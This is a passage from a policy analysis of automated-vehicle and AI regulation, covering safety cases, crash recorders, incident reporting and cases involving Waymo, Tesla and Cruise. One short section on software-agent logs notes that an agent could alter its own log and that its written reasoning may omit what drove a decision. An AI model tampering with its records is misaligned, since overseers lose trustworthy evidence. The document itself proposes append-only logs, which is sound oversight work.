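The government cites data published by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, to show that automated vehicles can improve safety. Peer-reviewed research by the company, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than with human drivers. There were 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, also using Waymo data, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than in the overall driving population.

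These differences are large, and the insurance study is a useful check because insurers record claims for their own purposes. These results make it hard to argue that no driverless car could meet the proposed standard. But they mostly compare Waymo with ordinary drivers rather than careful and competent ones, and the data come from American roads.

Under the government's tenth principle, a manufacturer that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data that come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's American figures would not meet that condition on their own. The government acknowledges that the findings concern one operator and may not hold for others or for future British services. Waymo's results support the policy of allowing driverless cars, but they are poor evidence that another company's car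 will yield at a British crossing.

### The AI Act requires a file

The EU's AI Act requires the technical documentation listed in its Annex IV for high-risk systems outside vehicle law. The file for a credit-scoring program must describe its purpose and design, the origin of its training data, how people will oversee it, its risk management system, its accuracy and any potentially discriminatory effects. It must also include signed and dated test reports and a plan for monitoring the program after sale. The provider must prepare all this before the program reaches the market and keep it up to date.

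Once the postponed duties apply, the provider of a credit-scoring program will assess its own compliance and sign a declaration. No authority has to read the file before sales begin. A biometric system needs an outside assessor only if its provider has not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. If the AI is part of a medical device that already needs outside assessment, that assessment also covers the AI requirements.

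The documentation required by Annex IV is easier to check for completeness than a safety case, since an inspector can easily see whether a test report is missing. But it shows less clearly how the documents support a conclusion. The provider must judge the remaining risks acceptable, but need not set out each claim and the assumptions it depends on. A file could contain an accurate report on 50,000 past loans without pointing out that few of the borrowers were self-employed.

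### When the applicant writes the case

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants approval, and so will look for evidence that supports it. If the claim is that a self-driving car yields to pedestrians, 10,000 successful simulated crossings may seem like enough. A team trying to disprove the claim would look for situations where the car might fail, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in low sun. Both teams could work honestly from the same data, but only the second is likely to find the fault. A manufacturer can submit a long and well-organised safety case without ever appointing a team to challenge it.

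Few outsiders can correct a safety case, because companies generally treat the supporting evidence as confidential. Confidentiality can also be a problem between companies. British officials have considered letting suppliers get a driving system approved separately from the car, which would avoid repeated assessments for different models. They listed withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. Under this arrangement, a carmaker might have to defend a vehicle without seeing all the evidence for its driving software.

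Some driving systems are also hard to break down into separate parts in the way the crossing example requires. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole task, from perceiving the street to deciding what to do. It may have no separate component that detects pedestrians or predicts their movements, so engineers have fewer intermediate steps to test between the camera image and the braking. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider specific requirements for such systems, noting that it is hard to see how they reach their decisions and hard to reproduce their results. Until those requirements exist, the safety evidence for a car with an end-to-end system has to depend more on how the whole vehicle behaves.

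Independent assessment is the most direct remedy. Consumer Reports warned that without it, American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It suggested that NHTSA evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to verify the driving system. In Europe, an approval authority or its technical service already assesses manufacturers, so the warning applies less strongly there. An outside assessor who only reads the manufacturer's documents can still miss what the manufacturer missed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) made this point about draft EU rules, saying that it would not be enough for authorities to audit whether a car could follow another country's traffic rules and that they should also test it on that country's roads.

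Confirmatory tests chosen by the assessor partly address this objection. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal under which assessors could test a car within, at the edge of or outside its design limits, on a track or in simulation. For the crossing claim, an assessor could add a pedestrian who turns back halfway. But the choice of scenarios depends partly on those in the safety case, and a virtual test can include only what the simulator can model. An assessor who uses the manufacturer's scenarios and simulator will probably repeat the manufacturer's mistakes.

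A failed test may also lead to discussion before refusal. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. If its results are consistent with the assessor's, the manufacturer develops a remedy and provides evidence of it. If not, the two discuss the discrepancy and agree on the next steps. This is a sensible way to find out whether a faulty sensor on the track caused the failure. It also gives the manufacturer a chance to explain away an unfavourable result, so the authority needs enough technical confidence to disagree.

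Fixed tests can still serve as a minimum. Regulators should not approve a car that fails to detect a pedestrian in clear daylight, however good the rest of its safety case is, though passing such a test would not prove a car safe. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars, to show that they detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

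### What the public learns

Manufacturers and the authority share most of this evidence only with each other. The public can read the UN rules and Britain's draft principles, and can learn that a vehicle has been approved, but these sources don't show which crossings the manufacturer tested or what it assumed about rain. The British government also left explainability out of its ten principles because it thought other parts of the system should deal with it. The Secretary of State will have to publish a yearly report on how self-driving vehicles perform, but it will come after approval and cover the fleet in general.

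A published summary of each safety case would fill some of the gap. For the crossing claim, it could give the area and speeds covered, the number of tests of each kind, the failures that engineers found and fixed, and the assumptions still in doubt. It would not need source code or raw sensor data, and a statement that the car slows to 40 km/h in heavy rain would reveal little to a competitor. The authority should check the summary against the full case, since a company writing alone would be tempted to leave out the failures.

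Such a summary would also let people contribute knowledge that the manufacturer lacks. Residents may know that one crossing floods every autumn, or that children from a nearby school run across it before the lights change. They can tell the authority only if they know that the safety case assumes otherwise.

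## Onboard records and accident investigation

After a collision, investigators need to know how the vehicle actually drove, which a safety case can only predict. A driverless taxi has no driver to interview, so much of the evidence has to come from recorders that the manufacturer built into the car and from data the company keeps on its own servers.

### Two recorders

Many ordinary cars already carry an event data recorder (EDR), which stores speed, acceleration and braking for a short period around a crash, and whether an airbag deployed. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report for the British government, Chen and Hynd (2025) warn that an EDR typically records only crashes severe enough to set off the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record, because a person weighs too little to slow the car enough to trigger the airbags.

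The UN rules for event data recorders (EDRs), which EUR-Lex reproduces, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's details, and the date and time from EDR data. This protects privacy, but investigators need other evidence to tie an EDR file to a particular accident. The rules are becoming more demanding. In March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group that drafts them chose 10 readings a second over 2 for the next version, although industry objected to the burden. At 50 km/h, a car travels 6.9 metres between readings at 2 a second and 1.4 metres at 10 a second.

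The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the driving system was doing. Part of its record consists of timestamps, which are short text entries that each give the time of an event. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a British call for evidence, expects them to show:

- when the system starts and stops driving;
- when a person brakes, accelerates or steers while the system is driving;
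- when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends;
- when the vehicle detects a collision.

Chen and Hynd add serious faults and requests for a person to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* also includes the moment the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

A collision or similar trigger makes the DSSAD save much fuller data, known as time-series data. These include sensor readings, the car's motion, and the acceleration, braking and steering that the driving system requested. UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, also requires camera images. In April 2026 the drafting group agreed that these must cover the seven seconds before the trigger and the seven seconds after it, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In May the responsible working party adopted amendments that made the images mandatory, and GlobalAutoRegs says the final June text includes them. At 50 km/h, a car travels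 97 metres in the seven seconds before an impact. The images would usually show when a pedestrian came into view, but not a sign that the car misread two streets earlier.

Choosing what should trigger a recording is still a problem. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the carmakers' and suppliers' associations object that several triggers for lorries and buses, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. The UN group is also still discussing whether to record near misses. In February, the group had not yet decided whether storage must be fire-resistant, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

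### One collision, field by field

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows what investigators can learn from each record. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when it braked, and that the area near its front right headlight hit a student who was on foot. The student fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services.

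American law does not require the UN recorders. If the car had carried both, an investigator could have used them as follows.

| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EDR: speed and braking | How much speed the car had lost by the impact | Possibly everything, if the impact was too light to trigger it |
| DSSAD: system on or off | Whether software was driving | Whether it was driving well |
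| DSSAD: human override | Whether someone in the car braked or steered | What remote staff did |
| DSSAD: times of the emergency manoeuvre and collision | How long the manoeuvre lasted before the impact | Whether it could have started sooner |
| Time series: images and sensor data | When the student came into view | Whether the software recognised a person |
| Time series: requested braking and actual motion | Whether the brakes did what the software requested | Why the software requested it at that moment |

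Suppose the images showed the student stepping into the road 1.5 seconds before the impact, and the software requested hard braking 0.9 seconds later (both figures are invented). The car would have travelled almost 7 metres in between. The software might have failed to detect the student, mistaken them for a shadow, or predicted that they would stop. It might also have delayed braking because another car was close behind. The records would establish the delay without showing which of these caused it.

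A list of the objects the system had detected would rule out some explanations, and the UN group approved definitions for such data in February. Engineers could also feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software and change one thing at a time, for instance removing the car behind. They would need sensor data of nearly the original quality and the system's internal state at the start of the recording, and usually only the manufacturer has these. Even with this data, the test might show what changed the decision without showing how the software reached it, especially if a single neural network does all the driving.

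### Black boxes for robots and high-risk AI

In 2017 the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box" to record its sensor data and relevant internal states. They called it ethical because they considered such a record essential for establishing who is responsible when a robot causes harm, though the device itself makes no ethical judgements. They modelled it on the flight recorder, and Winfield and colleagues credit air accident investigation with contributing to commercial flying's outstanding safety record.

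Flight recorders work well partly because the law requires them and an independent body reads them. Most robots have neither a legal requirement to carry a recorder nor an independent body to read it. The higher investigator grades of IEEE 7001 require robots to log decisions as well as sensor data, which would help answer the question that the car's records left open.

The EU's AI Act is more general. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The Act lists the fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk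 systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, have to work out which events to log.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have a similar duty. Like the other high-risk duties, these have not taken effect yet and will not cover driverless cars. Six months is short for a harm that people discover slowly. An applicant who learns after eight months that a program had rejected almost everyone over 50 may find that the employer has already deleted the log, and would have to argue that the program's purpose required a longer period.

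### What a software agent's log must hold

An office agent has no airbags or brakes, and it may do harm that nobody notices for months, such as paying the wrong supplier. Its log therefore has to run continuously instead of waiting for a trigger. To reconstruct such a mistake, an investigator would need:

- the exact instruction, who gave it, and what the agent had permission to do;
- the model's version and settings, and any standing instructions;
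- everything the agent read, including web pages and messages from other agents;
- each command it sent to a tool, and the result;
- each approval that a person gave or refused, and the information the agent gave that person beforehand.

The log has to include copies of web pages and files, because the content at a link may change. It should also include failed commands, such as the agent's attempt to open the file in the earlier example of the missing March invoices.

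The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, but only as a clue, because it can omit whatever decided the outcome. Replaying the task is a better test, and it is easier with an agent than with a car because most of the agent's inputs are digital and the log can reproduce them exactly. A language model's output is often partly random, so an engineer may have to run the task many times to see how often the mistake recurs.

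An agent that can change files on a company's server might also change its own log, by accident or otherwise. The log should therefore go to a separate system where the agent can add entries but not edit or delete them. The log will contain customers' emails and perhaps passwords, so the company needs to restrict who can read it.

### Who may read a car's records

The draft UN text that Sidley describes requires protection against tampering, standard data formats, and manufacturers' help in interpreting the data. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, people could retrieve data from the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are stored in the car or elsewhere. In cars with manual controls, the display would also show when the automated driving system had been switched on and off, although data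 protection law might limit access to these times.

These provisions make the data readable but don't settle who has a right to them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022), the DSSAD's primary purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control. The drafters did not design it mainly for liability disputes.

Britain is still working out what rights insurers should have to vehicle data. An insurer needs to know whether the person or the system was driving, because liability depends on it. The Law Commissions recommended that whoever controls the data should have a duty to disclose what insurers need to decide claims fairly and accurately. The Automated Vehicles Act did not impose this duty, but it lets ministers require disclosure as a condition of authorising a vehicle or licensing an operator. The Department for Transport accepted the recommendation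 and said it would consider requiring disclosure. Without a requirement, insurers would probably need separate agreements with the companies that hold the data and with their own customers.

Insurers also want to know where the car was, and they point out that German law already requires location data for automated vehicles. The draft UN regulation that the department describes includes a location for each timestamp, which would help show whether the car had left the area it was designed for.

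The Law Commissions proposed keeping the necessary data for 39 months. People in Britain generally have three years to bring a personal injury claim, and the other three months allow time to retrieve the data. The UN guidelines, as the department described them in November 2025, set no period. A company could comply with the guidelines but delete its records after a year, leaving someone who claimed later with no evidence of who was driving.

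The department lists the costs of storage and security as objections, along with energy use and carbon emissions. Storing timestamps costs very little. A car that wrote 100 entries of 100 bytes each day would produce about 12 megabytes in 39 months, roughly the size of a few photographs. Keeping camera images or sensor data for every car would cost far more, and the department expects to require only the data that insurers need to investigate claims.

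Privacy is a stronger objection. A record of each place where someone switched on the driving system over 39 months could reveal where they live, work and worship. Keeping locations only for collisions would reduce the intrusion, but a car may not detect that it has brushed against a cyclist. If the cyclist complains two years later, the routine entries may be the only evidence that the car was there and driving itself.

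Insurers also want data to set premiums and to assess crashes between other vehicles that an automated car may have caused. Manufacturers generally support sharing the data needed to determine liability, but want any disclosure to be proportionate. The case for sharing data to set premiums is much weaker, because an insurer can compensate a victim without knowing how the customer usually travels.

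### *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American lawsuit shows what can happen when the manufacturer controls the data. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road, but he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, according to Electrek, a news site. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

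Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have certain data from the crash. The plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who found the data, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million*, and Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) describes how an anonymous hacker helped recover them. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data were there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

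In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette Law School, 2025). It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The jury did not give detailed reasons for its verdict, so it is hard to tell how much the recovered data or Tesla's earlier denial influenced it.

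Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

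Even if Tesla wins, the dispute over the data is a good argument for letting outsiders read a car's records without the manufacturer's help. Regulation 185 would not have let these plaintiffs do that, because it covers automated driving systems, not driver assistance.

### Investigation without blame

A company that expects to be sued has a reason to withhold damaging evidence. Aviation reduces this problem by separating accident investigation from punishment. Under international rules, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and courts and regulators deal with blame in separate proceedings.

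Britain plans to have independent inspectors establish the causes of automated vehicle incidents without assigning blame, as its existing branches do for air, rail and marine accidents. A separate in-use regulator will be able to fine companies and suspend or withdraw their authorisations and licences. Companies that mislead regulators about safety can also be prosecuted.

Separating accident investigation from enforcement encourages people to talk. An engineer who knows that a test went badly is more likely to tell an inspector who cannot fine her employer. Separation also allows a broader investigation. A regulator that has proved a breach has little need to look further, whereas an inspector can ask why the company's tests missed the fault. The answer may involve the authority that accepted the safety case, which is a good reason to keep the inspector independent of that authority too.

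The aviation model suits driverless fleets in one respect, since many cars run the same software and a single investigation can lead to a correction in all of them. But there are far more road collisions than air crashes, so investigators will have to choose which ones to examine. The NTSB also depends on others to act on its recommendations, because it cannot order a recall or fine a company. American law keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, though the parties can use facts that its investigators gathered. An injured person therefore still needs a court, and may have to argue there for access to the data.

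### A Waymo passes a school bus

The NTSB is investigating Waymo vehicles that passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Its preliminary account of one case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), concerns an empty robotaxi on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

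Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped correctly, and it set off again after a remote agent gave it wrong information. That sequence doesn't establish the cause, which the NTSB has yet to determine. The agent may have been careless or seen a poor or delayed image. Waymo may also have been wrong to let a one-word answer outweigh whatever had made the car stop. A traffic court would need to know little more than that the car passed the bus, but investigators trying to prevent a repeat need to know what was on the agent's screen, how much time the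 agent had to answer, and how Waymo trains its remote staff.

A UN recorder might have captured little of this. Its timestamps would have shown that the system was driving, but it might not have saved any images without a collision. The Department for Transport's list of likely data also does not include messages to or from remote staff. In this case, the bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so investigators had a record that Waymo did not control.

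NHTSA, which unlike the NTSB can order recalls, had opened its own inquiry in October 2025. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The January incident happened a month after the recall. Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

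Enforcement therefore produced a correction within two months, but the correction was not enough. The NTSB's investigation may explain why, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board has added another illegal pass, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). By the time the final report appears, Waymo will probably have replaced the software that drove past the bus in January, so investigators and others will be able to replay the incident only if the company has kept the old version.

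## Reporting incidents after deployment

Investigators can examine only the incidents they know about. In Austin, the school buses had cameras and Texas officials counted the illegal passes, but most incidents leave no such independent record. Regulators therefore require companies to report incidents involving their own systems. The most detailed scheme now operating is the American Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 and has amended three times.

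Before then, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automated systems from the press, the police or companies that chose to notify it, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers already filed quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries. But NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that these reports were due only after someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automated systems.

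### Which crashes count

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) binds 106 named manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company may have to report a crash even if its automated car touches nothing, for example if the car brakes so abruptly that the driver behind swerves into a cyclist.

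A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because its software had handed control back one second before the impact. The window also takes in some crashes that the system did not cause, such as one where the driver switched it off and ran a red light 25 seconds later. A report is therefore evidence that the system was involved, but not that it was at fault.

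The deadline depends on the harm and the type of system. The five days run from when the company has notice of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a person taken to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
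| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

If a driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the robotaxi company does not have to report it. If the robotaxi reverses into a bollard and does the same damage, the company must report it the following month. If the other driver in the first crash goes to hospital, the company must report the crash within five days, because an injury in any of the vehicles counts. The company must also report a collision like the one in Santa Monica within five days, however minor the injuries, because the car struck a pedestrian.

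Companies must report an allegation without waiting to verify it. If they later learn something materially new about a serious crash, they must update certain fields in the report, but they don't have to seek more details. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

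The order does not cover incidents without an impact, so Waymo did not have to report passing the school buses. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. This excludes some of the most useful warnings, since a car that drives past a bus while children are boarding has shown the same fault whether or not a child steps out. In a January 2026 survey by Consumer Reports, 89% of Americans wanted companies to have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety.

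### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports in monthly data files. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the files include the company, the vehicle model, the road conditions, what the car hit and a written narrative. The agency removes personal information, the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. A company must justify every request and, in the narrative, bracket the passages it considers confidential. NHTSA keeps the material secret until its chief counsel decides, so a properly filed request takes effect immediately, even if the chief counsel later denies it.

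These are three of the fields that outsiders need most. Researchers need the software version to tell whether a crash happened before or after an update meant to prevent it, and the operational design domain to tell whether the car was driving in conditions it was built for. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that the account of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. That seems right, particularly since the brackets already let a company withhold a sensor's specifications and still disclose that the car hit someone.

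### The 2025 changes and the 2026 renewal

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to send an update. NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days because companies had to keep staff on call at weekends, even though the agency often didn't follow up until several days later. Companies also tended to phone the agency about the worst crashes straight away. Those calls are voluntary, so the agency now depends on companies' goodwill for the earliest warnings.

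Some of the other changes lost little information. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no incidents to report, and two companies involved in the same crash need not both report it unless they have different information. It is more doubtful whether NHTSA should have stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised this change and argued that NHTSA should have dealt with underreporting instead.

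American agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information in this way. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, the agency requested another three years and estimated the burden at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. It expects 9,574 reports annually, at about two hours each:

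- 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes;
- 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly reports of automated driving system crashes;
- 445 updates.

NHTSA puts the labour cost of reporting at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 a report. The work averages 175 hours for each of the expected 110 companies, though a few large companies will do much more.

The order runs for three years from April 2025. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that NHTSA intended to propose a permanent rule in November 2025, but in May 2026 the agency was still planning it. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that in June 2026 the agency withdrew the proposed AV STEP programme, which would have offered companies possible exemptions from vehicle standards in return for reporting and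 publishing more information.

### When the company does not know

The duty to report a crash starts only when the company has notice of it. NHTSA defines notice broadly, so a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a newspaper article is enough, even if the company doesn't believe it. This stops companies from ignoring allegations, but it does not require them to find out about crashes.

Consumer Reports cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed that programme to transmit crash data or to meet the reporting order.

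Consumer Reports wants to require companies to identify and report crashes if they have the technology to monitor their vehicles. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not only a car's data link. That definition covers a company that ignores a complaint, but not one that never receives a complaint. The Consumer Reports proposal would still need a limit, because a duty to use every available sensor would amount to constant surveillance of private drivers. A carmaker able to receive a signal when an airbag deploys could reasonably be required to act on it.

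The present rule gives manufacturers a reason not to fit their cars with good data links. A manufacturer that does will hear of more crashes, report more and look more dangerous than a competitor that waits for customers to call. The problem is smaller for robotaxis, because their operators monitor them closely and need to recover them after a crash.

### Crashes without miles

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so the published incident counts cannot show which fleet is safer.

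Take two invented fleets. Fleet A has 40 crashes in 20 million miles, and fleet B has 10 in 2 million.

- Fleet A: 40 ÷ 20 = 2 crashes per million miles
- Fleet B: 10 ÷ 2 = 5 crashes per million miles

Fleet A has four times as many crashes, but fleet B's crash rate per mile is two and a half times fleet A's. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Fleet B drove one-eleventh of the combined miles, so if both fleets had the same underlying risk, it would be expected to have four or five of the 50 crashes. The probability of it having ten or more would be about 1 in 75.

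A real comparison would need more than mileage, because fleet B might drive in a crowded city centre while fleet A drives mostly on quiet suburban roads. Crashes that operators never hear about can also distort the rates. If fleet A's operator had heard of only one crash in three, the fleet's true rate would be 6 per million miles, higher than fleet B's.

NHTSA refused to add mileage to the order's reporting requirements in 2026. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way of comparing companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. This is partly convincing for early warning, since a single report of a car failing to detect a pedestrian may justify an inquiry whatever the fleet's mileage. But if a robotaxi company's reports double in a year, NHTSA needs the mileage to know whether the cars are performing worse or the fleet has grown.

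The extra work would probably be modest for companies that run their own fleets. If all 110 companies spent an hour a month working out their mileage, they would add 1,320 hours a year, about 7% of the present burden. Some makers of privately owned cars would have more difficulty, because they do not receive the data needed to calculate how far people drive with Level 2 assistance switched on.

### Monitoring duties in UN and EU rules

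The UN regulations adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to both monitor and report on their automated driving systems in service. This reduces the notice problem, because a manufacturer that has made no arrangement to learn of crashes is already in breach.

The UN scheme has three kinds of report. Manufacturers send the authority an initial report of a serious event before they have established the cause. A short-term report gives a fuller account and any remedy. Periodic reports cover the performance of the whole fleet, which may reveal patterns that no single event would. Earlier UN guidelines on assessing automated driving called for periodic figures per hour of operation or per kilometre driven, which would supply the missing denominator. The reports go to authorities, and the regulations do not create a public database like the American one, so the reports would be less useful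 to journalists than NHTSA's files, though more useful to regulators.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems not covered by vehicle law to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

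The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The general limit is 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, but this falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The test of likely causation makes Article 73 narrower than the American order. A US carmaker has to report a crash even if it is sure that its software did not cause it, so NHTSA can form its own view. Under the AI Act, the provider first judges whether its own product is likely to have caused the harm. That will often be difficult when the harm is to fundamental rights. If a recruitment program rejects nearly everyone over 50, no single rejection looks like an incident, and the provider will find the pattern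 only by analysing many decisions. But Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, so they cannot just wait for complaints.

Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider has to investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule for American robotaxis would help investigators replay an incident with the original software. Like the right to an explanation, the reporting duty depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so in practice it will probably begin in December 2027.

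| | US Standing General Order | UN regulations | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Notice of an actual or alleged crash | Specified events that the manufacturer's monitoring should detect | Awareness of a serious incident with an established or likely link to the system |
| Must the company monitor its product? | Not under the order | Yes | Yes, under Article 72 |
| What the public sees | Monthly files, with some fields withheld | No public database | No public database |

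### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She was seriously injured.

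The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met city, state and federal officials on 3 October. Staff played the full video, or tried to, in several of those meetings, but a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The company had meanwhile shown journalists a shorter clip that ended before the car moved off again.

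Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. It could correctly report that software was driving, that the car had struck a pedestrian and that she had gone to hospital, without mentioning that the car then dragged her. The dragging belonged in the narrative, one of the three fields that companies can ask to keep from the public.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it learned of the second movement from another agency and obtained the full footage on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

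- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, under a consent order in September;
- a criminal fine of $500,000 in November, under an agreement with federal prosecutors to defer prosecution.

The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size. Losing the permits was far more serious because it stopped the driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, but it cited the cost of expanding the business and growing competition, so the incomplete report was at most one cause.

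Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive them. But in the November agreement, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A company's own inquiry is therefore weak protection against a misleading report, even when outside lawyers conduct it. Criminal liability is a stronger deterrent, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also provides for it.

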